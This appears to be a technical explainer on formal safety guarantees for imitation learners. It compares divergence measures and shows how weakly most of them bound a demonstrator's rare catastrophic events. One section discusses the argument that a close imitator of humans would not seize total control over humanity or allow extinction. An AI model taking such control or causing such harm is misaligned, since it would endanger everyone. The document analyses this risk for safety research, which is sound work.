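# Formal guarantees for imitation learners that match a demonstrator's distribution

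## The argument that a close imitator inherits its demonstrator's safety

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. It suits tasks where the right behaviour is easier to show than to specify with a rule or a numerical reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace its uses from early self-driving cars and helicopter flight to current robotics and game playing. Language models learn from human text in the same way.

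Imitation learning also attracts people who worry about what capable AI systems might do. If a careful person almost never does some terrible thing, a machine that acts as that person would should almost never do it either, even if nobody foresaw the terrible thing or wrote a rule against it. However, no learned system copies a person exactly, and when the person does the terrible thing very rarely, a small error in the copy could make the machine do it many times more often.

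### Demonstrators, imitators and trajectories

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) mentions a sales representative at a software company who deals with potential clients by email. Suppose the company wants a program that answers those emails as she would. She is the *demonstrator*, the person or policy whose behaviour the program should copy, and the program is the *imitator*.

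Her work alternates between actions, which are the replies she sends, and observations, which are whatever comes back, such as an order, a complaint or silence. The *history* at any moment is the full record of both up to then. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history. The representative has a policy even if she could not describe it. Given the same thread on two mornings, she might offer a call on one and send a price list on the other, and her policy gives the probability of each.

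A *trajectory* is a whole sequence of actions and observations, such as one client's correspondence from first enquiry to signed contract. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in a trajectory. An *event* is a set of trajectories. For example, the event "the client receives another client's confidential prices" is the set of all correspondences in which that happens. A *bad event* is one that people want to keep unlikely.

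Each policy, at work among the same clients, gives every trajectory a probability. One finds it by multiplying along the sequence:

P(trajectory) = π(a₁ | h₁) · E(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · E(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · … · π(a_H | h_H) · E(o_H | h_H, a_H)

Here π is the policy, a is an action, o is an observation, h is the history before the action, and E is the environment, in this case the clients. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its trajectories. When the imitator's probability for a trajectory is divided by the demonstrator's, the E terms cancel because the clients respond in the same way to both, and only the two policies' action probabilities remain. This is why, as Cohen and colleagues remark, an imitator does not have to learn how its environment works.

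The simplest way to build an imitator is *behaviour cloning*, which treats the task as ordinary supervised learning. The company collects the representative's past correspondence and trains a model to predict each of her replies from the history before it. The usual training score is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's action. If the model gave her actual reply a probability of one half, the loss for that reply is 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the losses along a trajectory add up to minus the log of that trajectory's probability, leaving out the probabilities of the clients' messages, which the model cannot affect. Foster and colleagues conclude that a learner that minimises log loss reply by reply is also fitting the demonstrator's distribution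 over whole trajectories by maximum likelihood.

Their main guarantee needs *realizability*, the assumption that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models the learner considers. For a neural network, this would mean that some setting of its weights reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities exactly. Cohen and colleagues make the same assumption over a far larger class, which could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, but they concede that a computational model of a person will never match her exactly.

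### Text prediction as a case of imitation

In its first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of existing text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how this fits the scheme above. The history is the context plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. Under this mapping, the standard training objective for language models is behaviour cloning with log loss. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a training corpus as a set of demonstrations of human behaviour.

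So the company could build its assistant by training a language model on the representative's mailbox. The horizon would then be several hundred tokens for a single email, rather than a few dozen replies for a client. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) extends the notion of imitation further, to object recognition systems, which copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation programs, which copy human translators.

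The argument applies less well to the chatbots people use. A general language model's demonstrator is a whole population of writers, including swindlers, so a close imitator would write like a swindler wherever a swindler was probably writing. Developers also keep training these models after the imitation stage. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), all leading language models are reinforcement learners, trained to maximize a reward with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive *base policy*.

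### Why the comparison covers whole trajectories

Comparing the assistant with the representative one email at a time, and counting how often they differ, would miss bad events that no single email contains. Suppose she sometimes takes five per cent off a client's price. If the assistant takes a further five per cent off in each of twenty successive emails, each email looks like one she might have sent, but the client ends up paying about 36 per cent of the original price.

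A further problem is that an imitator's actions change the situations it faces next. An odd reply can draw an odd answer, and the thread drifts away from anything in the representative's mailbox, so the training data contain no examples of how to recover. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded how many mistakes this can cause, in a result that Cohen and colleagues review. If the imitator errs at a rate ε per reply on threads that the representative herself produced, the chance that it makes a first mistake within H replies is at most Hε. After that mistake, every remaining reply, up to H of them, may also be wrong, so the expected number of mistakes can approach H²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand over fifty replies, the chance of any mistake is at most five per cent, but the bound on the expected number of mistakes is 2.5.

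Foster and colleagues remove the second factor of H by measuring the chance that the two policies disagree anywhere along the trajectory, for a demonstrator who always answers the same history in the same way. Both policies have the same history until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whether the imitator or the demonstrator writes the emails. Evidence from the demonstrator's recorded threads therefore also applies to threads that the imitator writes, with no extra factor for drift. Anything after the first disagreement needs no separate accounting, since the whole trajectory already counts as a failure. If the demonstrator's replies vary, even two perfect copies would disagree by chance, so one has to compare the probabilities of trajectories instead.

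Matching the demonstrator's trajectory distribution has become the normal way to state the goal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a divergence between the two trajectory distributions a natural measure of imitation. Sriraman and colleagues recall a converse due to Foster's group, which shows that for any two policies there is some reward on which the imitator falls short by about as much as the distance between their trajectory distributions allows. Someone who does not know in advance which reward matters can therefore hardly ask for less than close distributions. A suitable bound on the distance also covers all bad events at once, including those nobody thought to list.

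### The argument in four premises

With these definitions the informal thought becomes an argument that one can check line by line.

1. The demonstrator makes the bad event very unlikely.
2. The imitator's trajectory distribution is within some distance of the demonstrator's.
3. That distance limits the probability of the bad event under the imitator.
4. The situation in use is the one the guarantee covers.

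Conclusion: the imitator makes the bad event unlikely.

Premise 1 has to be true of the person who produced the data, including their slips. Sriraman and colleagues study a demonstrator whose recorded actions are wrong a fraction η of the time. If η is 2 per cent, only about 36 per cent of fifty-step recordings contain no slip. They prove that once η exceeds roughly one over the horizon, the number of recordings a learner needs to match the slip-free demonstrator grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the learner knows how the slips arise. This result applies when the learner has only recordings to learn from. A company that trains an assistant on the mailbox of a representative who is occasionally careless should expect the assistant to make similar mistakes.

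Most of the technical work goes into premise 2, which has been doubted since the approach was first proposed. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a "copycat" system whose main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", then gives a counterexample. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95 per cent of trials, and in the rest the pile collapses. A robot can stack them too, but it needs ten seconds, which the person never takes. It can also fail in the same way the person does. By many natural measures of closeness, the robot's best imitation is therefore to fail every time. It then does only what the person sometimes does, but an outcome that had a probability of 5 per cent has become certain. Christiano concluded that imitators do not have the copycat's guarantee, and that the result depends on how a system approximates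 behaviour it cannot match exactly.

Premise 3 is pure mathematics, and for some distances it is easy to prove. Rohatgi and colleagues give a general form: if every whole trajectory is given a score between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the Hellinger distance between them. Suppose a correspondence scores 1 if no confidential prices leak and 0 if they do. The shortfall in the average score then equals the increase in the probability of a leak, so the distance limits that increase. Whether this limit is useful depends on how small the distance is compared with the demonstrator's own probability of a leak, and on which measure of distance has been bounded.

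Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it mostly concerns the world around the imitator. Much of the theory assumes separate episodes that start afresh, but Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can restart a relationship with a real client. Their own results drop that assumption, though the strongest of them need a condition they call fairness: the environment and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. A client who discovers that a program writes the emails, and starts probing it for discounts, breaks the condition. Successful imitation might also break it, if people then use imitators in ways no demonstrator has experienced. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post that made the informal case for imitation, proposed running very many imitated humans much faster than people think. One commenter replied that humans may not be safe in extreme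 or unusual circumstances, and that their imitations would share the fault. Running at many times normal speed among thousands of copies seems to be such a circumstance, and no recording could show what the demonstrator would do in it.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to the risk that an AI system takes total control over humanity and then causes or allows its extinction. "No human has ever gained total control over humanity," they write, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did gain it. An imitator that did both would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human" and easy to tell from a real person. Cohen and Hutter think an advanced imitator will probably copy people well.

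That makes their case for premise 1 about as strong as it could be. They base premise 2 on the expectation that advanced learners will be good at the task their designers train them for, and most of the paper rebuts six arguments to the contrary. But the simple version of the argument doesn't quantify how close the imitator is to a human. An imitator could pass for human on every ordinary occasion and still depart from human behaviour once in a million, and an event of this size would only need to happen once. A theorem would have to specify how close the imitator is and how likely such an event could still be.

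### How the question became a research programme

Researchers in AI safety began asking for such theorems around 2016. Christiano was sketching designs that rely on imitation. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* connected these designs to a 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, and suggested that demonstrators who themselves use AI could take an imitator well past ordinary human performance. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compared rewarding the imitator for fooling a judge with scoring it by log probability. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to train a system on a large collection of questions and one person's answers so that some statistical guarantee covers its later answers. They knew of no work on what guarantees were possible. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved one in 2021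 (journal publication 2022) for an idealised Bayesian learner that lets the demonstrator choose when its models disagree. Their last theorem bounds the probability of a bad event under the imitator in terms of its probability under the demonstrator. The bound shrinks as the demonstrator's probability does, but far more slowly. Learning theorists then studied methods in common use. Foster, Block and Misra analysed log-loss cloning in 2024, and Rohatgi's group showed in 2025 how the guarantees weaken when realizability fails. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (October 2026) proved bounds for a divergence that grows large when an imitator does what its demonstrator almost never does.

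## Four ways to measure how far an imitator is from its demonstrator

An imitator can be close to its demonstrator by one measure and infinitely far away by another, so readers need to know which measure a guarantee of closeness bounds. Researchers mostly use total variation, forward KL, reverse KL and squared Hellinger distance. Two stricter measures, the chi-squared divergence and the likelihood-ratio bound, matter when a bad event is very rare.

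### One question and three possible replies

Suppose a client emails to ask what the software costs. The sales representative sends the price list 80 per cent of the time and offers a call 19.9 per cent of the time. In the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases, she attaches the wrong file and sends the client another client's confidential prices.

Two imitators fail to match her distribution of replies in opposite ways. The *broad* imitator keeps the two ordinary replies in about the right proportion but attaches the wrong file a tenth of the time. The *narrow* imitator attaches the wrong file exactly as often as she does but otherwise always sends the price list and never offers a call.

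| Reply | Representative | Broad imitator | Narrow imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.999 |
| Call | 0.199 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Wrong file | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.001 |

A company worried about leaks would prefer the narrow imitator. By some measures, though, the broad one is much the closer of the two. Write p for the representative's probability of a reply and q for the imitator's. With sums over the possible replies and natural logarithms, the definitions are:

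- Total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|
- Forward KL = KL(demonstrator‖imitator) = Σ p ln(p/q)
- Reverse KL = KL(imitator‖demonstrator) = Σ q ln(q/p)
- Squared Hellinger distance = Σ (√p − √q)²
- Chi-squared divergence = Σ (q − p)²/p
- Likelihood-ratio bound = the smallest c for which q ≤ c·p for every reply

For the two imitators they come to:

| Measure | Broad imitator | Narrow imitator |
|---|---|---|
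| Total variation | 0.099 | 0.199 |
| Forward KL | 0.100 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0.367 | 0.222 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.084 | 0.210 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9.81 | 0.249 |
| Likelihood-ratio bound | 100 | 1.25 |

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the imitator's and the demonstrator's probabilities for the same event. For the broad imitator that event is the wrong file, and for the narrow one it is the call. Total variation depends only on how much probability has moved, so the broad imitator would be just as far away if, instead of the extra wrong files, it sent a harmless reply that the representative never sends.

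*Forward KL* averages over what the demonstrator does. It is infinite for the narrow imitator, which gives no probability to something she does a fifth of the time, because p ln(p/q) grows without limit as q falls to zero. Most neural networks never give an action a probability of exactly zero, but if the narrow imitator offered a call once in a million times, its forward KL would still be about 2.25. The broad imitator's forward KL is only 0.100. All of this comes from the ordinary replies, which have lost a tenth of their probability, while the wrong file's term in the sum is slightly negative, at −0.005. If the extra wrong files had been harmless replies instead, forward KL would have been 0.104. Forward KL therefore reflects the loss of probability from the demonstrator's usual behaviour but barely depends on where that probability went.

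*Reverse KL* averages over what the imitator does, which changes the order of the two imitators. The broad imitator's wrong files contribute 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, and its shortfall on the other replies brings the total down to 0.367. The narrow imitator's missing call adds nothing directly, and its 0.222 comes from sending the price list too often. In general, reverse KL has no explicit penalty for leaving out some of the demonstrator's behaviour, but an arbitrarily large one for doing what the demonstrator would hardly ever do (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019, *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*).

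The literature calls forward KL *mode-covering* and reverse KL *mode-seeking*, where a mode is one of the demonstrator's common ways of acting. These are tendencies of imperfect models. If the model class contains the demonstrator's exact policy, each divergence is zero only at that policy, so minimizing either one gives the same result. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) therefore limits the contrast to model families that are not expressive enough.

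*Squared Hellinger distance* is the same in both directions and never exceeds 2. It uses the square roots of the probabilities, which gives small probabilities more weight than they have in total variation. The wrong file accounts for 0.081 of the broad imitator's distance of 0.084. But dropped actions also add heavily to the distance, so the narrow imitator is still further from the demonstrator.

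The *chi-squared divergence* and the *likelihood-ratio bound* both divide by the demonstrator's probability, which makes them very sensitive to an imitator that does rare things too often. Suppose a demonstrator does something once in a billion times and an imitator does it once in a thousand. Reverse KL is only about 0.013, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The chi-squared divergence is about 1,000, and the likelihood-ratio bound is a million.

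### Which kind of closeness implies which

Several of these measures belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable *order*. As van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show, the divergence never falls as the order rises. This puts the measures on a ladder:

squared Hellinger ≤ reverse KL ≤ ln(1 + chi-squared) ≤ ln c

For the broad imitator, the four measures are 0.084, 0.367, 2.38 and 4.61. A guarantee that bounds any one of them also bounds those listed before it. Squared Hellinger distance is symmetric, so it is also at most forward KL.

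Total variation joins the ladder through *Pinsker's inequality*, which holds for KL in either direction:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

With a forward KL of 0.100, the broad imitator's total variation can be at most 0.22, and it is really 0.099. The square root makes this conversion expensive when the aim is a very small number. To guarantee a total variation of one in a thousand this way, one needs a KL of two in a million. (Some authors, van Erven and Harremoës among them, leave the factor ½ out of total variation, so the constants differ from paper to paper.) Squared Hellinger distance bounds total variation on both sides:

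½ · squared Hellinger ≤ total variation ≤ √(squared Hellinger)

These bounds follow from two inequalities that *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) lists among the known results. For the broad imitator, the bounds put total variation between 0.04 and 0.29.

Sason and Verdú note that no general "reverse Pinsker" inequality bounds KL by total variation, because two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily large KL. Suppose that a demonstrator never takes some action and the imitator takes it once in a thousand times. Total variation, forward KL and squared Hellinger distance are then all about 0.001, while reverse KL is infinite. This is the most awkward of the failed conversions for safety, because the safety argument is meant to rule out the very actions that the demonstrator never takes. Conversion also fails in the other direction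 for the narrow imitator, whose reverse KL is small but whose forward KL is infinite.

The conversions can be made to work with extra assumptions. One result in Sason and Verdú's survey implies that reverse KL is at most four times the squared total variation, divided by the demonstrator's smallest probability for any outcome. For a single reply from the broad imitator, this gives an upper bound of 39, which is too loose to be useful when the actual value is 0.367. The bound is also useless for whole trajectories, because it divides by the probability of the rarest trajectory, which is extremely small.

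A better rescue limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) uses a 1998 lemma by Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron: if the demonstrator's probability is never more than β times the imitator's, then

forward KL ≤ (2 + ln β) · squared Hellinger

The bound depends on β only through its logarithm, so even a very loose limit on the ratio is useful. *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) attributes the difficulty to outcomes where the ratio exceeds 4. For all other outcomes, squared Hellinger distance controls KL without a separate limit on the ratio.

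The lemma also works for reverse KL, with the roles swapped. If the imitator's probability is at most c times the demonstrator's, reverse KL is at most (2 + ln c) times the squared Hellinger distance. For the broad imitator, c is 100 and the bound is 0.55. The forward KL version is easier to use because a designer can meet its condition by building the imitator to give every action some minimum probability. The condition for reverse KL depends on how small the demonstrator's probabilities are, which nobody can raise or determine from a finite set of recordings.

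### From single replies to whole trajectories

A company would normally measure errors reply by reply, while the safety argument concerns entire correspondences. For KL the two fit together exactly. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, state the chain rule for sequences of tokens, and it holds equally when a client answers between the imitator's actions:

KL(P*‖P̂) = Σₜ E_{hₜ ∼ demonstrator} [ KL(π*(·|hₜ) ‖ π̂(·|hₜ)) ]

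Here P* and P̂ are the trajectory distributions of the demonstrator and the imitator, π* and π̂ are their policies, and hₜ is the history before action t. The rule holds for the same reason that log losses add up along a trajectory, and the environment's terms cancel as before.

The average is over histories that the *demonstrator* produced, which are what a mailbox contains. Reverse KL obeys the same rule with the roles exchanged, so it averages over histories that the *imitator* produced. Computing it also requires knowing how likely the demonstrator was to do what the imitator did in each history, and recordings of the demonstrator do not contain that information.

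Over fifty clients' questions like the one above, the broad imitator's forward KL would total 50 × 0.100, or about 5, and its reverse KL would total about 18.

Squared Hellinger distance cannot add up like this, since it never exceeds 2. It has an approximate chain rule instead. Let S be the sum over steps of the average squared Hellinger distance between the two policies, on histories from the demonstrator, and let D² be the squared distance between the trajectory distributions. Then

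D²/7 ≤ S ≤ 4H · D²

*Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) proves the left half. The proof builds hybrid distributions that take some steps from the demonstrator and the rest from the imitator. It then uses a theorem by T. S. Jayram to compare replacing the demonstrator with the imitator at every step to replacing it at only some steps. An earlier version of the bound had an extra logarithmic factor. *Near-Optimal Regret for Semi-Bandit Learning of Monotone Stochastic Problems* (2026) notes that the 7 drops to 1 when the steps are independent.

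The right half follows from applying the triangle inequality for Hellinger distance at each step. Xu and colleagues give it without the 4, but that version fails, for example, when the demonstrator occasionally takes an action that the imitator never takes and the two disagree at every step afterwards. The factor H is unavoidable because two policies that never choose the same action have a squared distance of 2 at every step, which sums to 2H, while the squared distance between their trajectory distributions is only 2. In the less extreme case of fifty independent replies from the broad imitator, the steps sum to 4.2 and the squared trajectory distance is 1.76.

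Likelihood ratios multiply across replies, so the narrow imitator's low bound of 1.25 for a single reply grows to 1.249⁵⁰, or about 67,000, over fifty replies. The trajectory that reaches this figure is fifty price lists in a row, which the narrow imitator produces 95 per cent of the time and the representative about once in 70,000. Fifty price lists may not matter to anyone, but dropping a common action out of caution is clearly not always harmless. Christiano's robot, which failed at stacking blocks every time because the person sometimes failed, has the same fault.

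### What each training method makes small

When behaviour cloning reduces expected log loss, it reduces forward KL by the same amount. This is because the imitator's expected log loss on the demonstrator's trajectories equals the forward KL between the two trajectory distributions plus a constant, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is. Xu and colleagues give this equivalence for the standard training of language models.

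In practice the learner sees only a finite sample. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model which gave zero probability to any text in its training corpus would have an infinite loss. Training therefore keeps the model's range of possible outputs wide, which also lets it produce valid sentences that nobody has written before. The drawback for a safety argument is that a wide range leaves room for bad outputs as well.

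*The Coverage Principle* (2025) identifies a benefit of the same tendency. It shows that next-token training improves *coverage*, the probability that a trained model places on high-quality responses, faster than it improves the log loss. Good coverage ensures that good answers are available for later training to select, but it does not limit how much probability the model places on bad ones.

A small forward KL on the training data also doesn't guarantee a small forward KL on new data. Log loss is unbounded, because a model can give the demonstrator's next action a probability arbitrarily close to zero. This is partly why Foster and colleagues state their finite-sample guarantee in squared Hellinger distance. Xu and colleagues obtain a finite-sample guarantee in forward KL, but they assume a bound on the log-ratio between the two policies at every step.

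Reverse KL enters training mainly as a penalty in reinforcement learning. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) writes the usual objective in this form:

expected reward − β · KL(new policy‖base policy)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In their paper on reward-maximising policies, Cohen and colleagues explain that the penalty is appealing as a safety measure because it is large when a new policy takes an action to which the base policy gives very low probability, even if ordinary distances between the two policies are small. However, the base policy is only an imitation of the demonstrator. Training with log loss keeps it close to the demonstrator in forward KL, but KL doesn't satisfy a triangle inequality that would combine this guarantee with the penalty's to bound how far the new policy is from the demonstrator.

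The gradients show how differently the two objectives act during training. A network gives each action a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* gives the gradient of forward KL with respect to an action's score as q − p. For reverse KL, it is q times the amount by which ln(q/p) exceeds its average. On the broad imitator's wrong file, the downward push is 0.10 from forward KL and 0.42 from reverse KL. If the narrow imitator offers a call once in a million times, the upward push on that score is 0.20 from forward KL and about 0.00001 from reverse KL. Training on reverse KL therefore quickly suppresses an action the demonstrator avoids, but does little to restore one the imitator has stopped taking.

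Adversarial training uses a *discriminator* that learns to tell the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) sets out what different adversarial methods minimise. The best-known, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), minimises the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the sum of the KLs from each distribution to an equal mixture of the two. It is symmetric and always finite. A close relative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), rewards the imitator differently for fooling the discriminator and so minimises reverse KL. The discriminator estimates the ratio of the two distributions from samples, so the demonstrator's probabilities are not needed.

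Ke and colleagues show that a discriminator from a restricted class gives only a lower bound on the divergence. They also show that methods that train against a discriminator compare average frequencies of situations and actions, and that the divergence between these averages is at most the divergence between whole trajectories. An imitator can therefore score well against its discriminator while its trajectory distribution is still far from the demonstrator's.

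A learner that can ask the demonstrator questions during training can reduce other measures. In DAgger, an older method, the demonstrator supplies the right action for situations the imitator's own actions have led to. Ke and colleagues interpret DAgger as reducing an upper bound on total variation, and they propose a version that uses the demonstrator's answers to reduce reverse KL directly.

### Experiments on the direction of KL

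Ke and colleagues preferred reverse KL because it can keep a simple learner from averaging a demonstrator's different choices. They describe a racing driver who steers left around an obstacle on some laps and right on others. A learner that can only represent a single fixed-width bell curve of steering angles minimizes log loss by aiming between the two, so it hits the obstacle. Under reverse KL, it picks one side. The crash depends on the learner being too simple to represent both options. In their experiments on small decision problems and reinforcement learning tasks, the reverse-KL learner settled on one of the demonstrator's modes, while the forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon learners steered between them.

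Adversarial methods might beat behaviour cloning when demonstrations are few because of the direction of KL they minimise, or because they also match how often the demonstrator visits each situation. To separate these explanations, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a version of AIRL that minimises forward KL and compared it with ordinary AIRL and behaviour cloning on simulated control tasks. They concluded that matching the visit frequencies contributed most, so mode-seeking seems to have contributed less.

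Language models allow cleaner comparisons because in *distillation*, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, the teacher can be queried for its probability of any token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes forward KL as, in effect, ordinary supervised learning on text from the teacher, and reverse KL as an average over text that the student writes.

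In recent experiments, forward KL worked better for teaching new material and reverse KL for preserving earlier abilities. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught a small model facts from recent news, and the model reached 38 per cent accuracy with forward KL and 11 per cent with reverse KL. The gap was smaller, 66 against 56 per cent, on a tool-use task where the model already had some ability. This fits the gradients above, since a student can hardly learn from reverse KL what it almost never writes. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students trained with reverse KL kept or improved their earlier abilities, while students trained with forward KL lost some. On one benchmark, a score of 60.1 rose to 64.3 with reverse KL and fell to 55.8 with forward KL. *UOPD* (2026) combines the two, applying reverse KL to the student's own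 actions and forward KL to the teacher's corrections.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is just as mixed. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found reverse KL better for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers too varied. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that forward KL made learning steadier but produced a worse final model. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL clearly better when the reference policy was a rough heuristic not worth copying strictly.

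All of these experiments score models on how well they do their tasks. A model that did something terrible once in ten thousand answers would score almost as well as one that never did, so the results are little evidence of which direction is safer.

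## What a distance bound says about a rare catastrophe

Premise 3 of the safety argument requires that closeness to the demonstrator limit how often the imitator causes a bad event. All the usual measures of closeness give reasonable limits for common events, but for very rare events the limits differ by many orders of magnitude, and the most popular measures give weak ones.

### Reducing trajectories to two outcomes

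Let q be the demonstrator's probability of causing the bad event somewhere in a trajectory, and let p be the imitator's. (The definitions in the previous section used these letters the other way round.) Grouping trajectories by whether they contain the bad event gives each policy a two-outcome distribution, with probabilities q and 1 − q for the demonstrator and p and 1 − p for the imitator.

Sorting outcomes into coarser groups never increases a divergence (the *data-processing inequality*). This holds for all six measures in the previous section. If the two trajectory distributions are within δ of each other, the two-outcome distributions are too, and we can solve for the largest p that this allows.

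For reverse KL, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give an exact breakdown that shows what the sorting throws away. In the notation used here it is

KL(imitator‖demonstrator) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + p · K₁ + (1 − p) · K₂

K₁ measures how differently the two policies bring about the bad event, and K₂ measures how differently they behave when it doesn't happen. Neither can be negative, so the two-outcome part is at most the whole divergence. Both are zero for an imitator that differs from the demonstrator only in how often the bad event happens. That imitator reaches the limit exactly under all six measures, so no proof could derive a smaller p from the distance alone.

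The limits are:

- Total variation: p ≤ q + δ
- Forward KL: p ≤ 1 − e^(−δ), approximately, when q is tiny
- Squared Hellinger distance: p ≤ (√q + √δ)²
- Reverse KL: the largest p for which p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ δ
- Chi-squared divergence: p ≤ q + √(δq)
- Likelihood-ratio bound of c: p ≤ cq

The forward KL limit comes from the two-outcome formula q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). When q is tiny, the first term is close to zero and the second to −ln(1 − p). The Hellinger limit keeps the bad event's term, (√p − √q)², and drops the other, which is much smaller.

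### A demonstrator who fails once in a billion trajectories

Suppose the sales representative leaks confidential prices in one in a billion correspondences, so q is 10⁻⁹, and a theorem guarantees that her imitator is within 0.01 of her. The table gives the largest p each guarantee allows, and includes a more careless and a more careful representative for comparison.

| Guarantee | q = 10⁻⁶ | q = 10⁻⁹ | q = 10⁻¹² |
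|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Forward KL of 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Reverse KL of 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Likelihood-ratio bound of 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The bounds on total variation, forward KL and squared Hellinger distance each allow the imitator to leak in one correspondence out of a hundred, ten million times as often as the representative. The limit on the imitator's leak rate would stay at about 0.01 even if the representative never leaked.

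An imitator that copies her in 99 per cent of correspondences and leaks in the rest shows why there is a floor. Its total variation distance from her is 0.01, the share of probability that has moved. Its forward KL is about −ln 0.99, also 0.01, because each of her ordinary correspondences has lost 1 per cent of its probability and the leaks have a weight of only one in a billion. Squared Hellinger distance does count the leaks, but they contribute only (√p − √q)², where p is the imitator's probability of leaking and q is hers. This approaches p as q shrinks but never exceeds it, however unlikely a leak would be for her.

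Reverse KL does better because the imitator pays p ln(p/q) for the bad event, and this price rises as q falls. For small p the limit works out at roughly

p ≈ δ / (ln(p/q) − 1)

With q at 10⁻⁹, the ratio p/q is about 800,000 and its logarithm is 13.6, so the limit on p is about 0.01/12.6, or 0.0008. The limit shrinks only as 1/ln(1/q), so a demonstrator a billion times more careful, with q at 10⁻¹⁸, would lower it only from 0.0008 to 0.0003. If reverse KL is 1 nat (the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural), the limit for q = 10⁻⁹ is about 0.06. One nat is not a large divergence for a long trajectory, since over fifty replies it averages 0.02 per reply.

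If the demonstrator's probability q of causing the catastrophe is zero, any finite reverse KL forces the imitator's probability p to be zero too. But it is hard to believe that any physically possible action has a probability of exactly zero for a human, and no amount of data could confirm that one does.

The advantage of reverse KL also shrinks as the target gets stricter. Suppose the company would accept an imitator that leaks ten times as often as the representative, so p may be 10⁻⁸. Total variation would have to be below 9 × 10⁻⁹ and reverse KL below 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, so the reverse KL bound is hardly any easier to meet. Reverse KL penalizes an imitator much more for multiplying a tiny probability by a million than for multiplying it by ten.

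Only the likelihood-ratio bound limits the imitator's risk in proportion to the demonstrator's. If c is 100 and the demonstrator becomes a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe, the limit on the imitator's risk also falls by a factor of a thousand. But c has to hold for whole trajectories. For the narrow imitator, c is 67,000 over fifty replies, so the limit for q = 10⁻⁹ would be about 7 × 10⁻⁵.

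### How many demonstrations a small limit requires

Many proofs first turn a Hellinger guarantee into one about total variation, because total variation limits the difference in probability by the same amount for every event. This step loosens the bound for rare events. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 only guarantees a total variation of at most √0.01, or 0.1, so this route only shows that p is at most 0.1, whereas the direct calculation gave 0.01.

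Going through total variation loses a factor of ten because total variation also has to allow for changes in common events. If the demonstrator does something half the time, a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 lets the imitator do it about 60 per cent of the time, a change of 0.1. The square root is steep near zero, so for an event whose probability starts there, a change of 0.1 in the square root of the probability changes the probability itself by only 0.01. Forward KL loses nearly as much through Pinsker's inequality, which turns a divergence of 0.01 into a total variation bound of 0.07.

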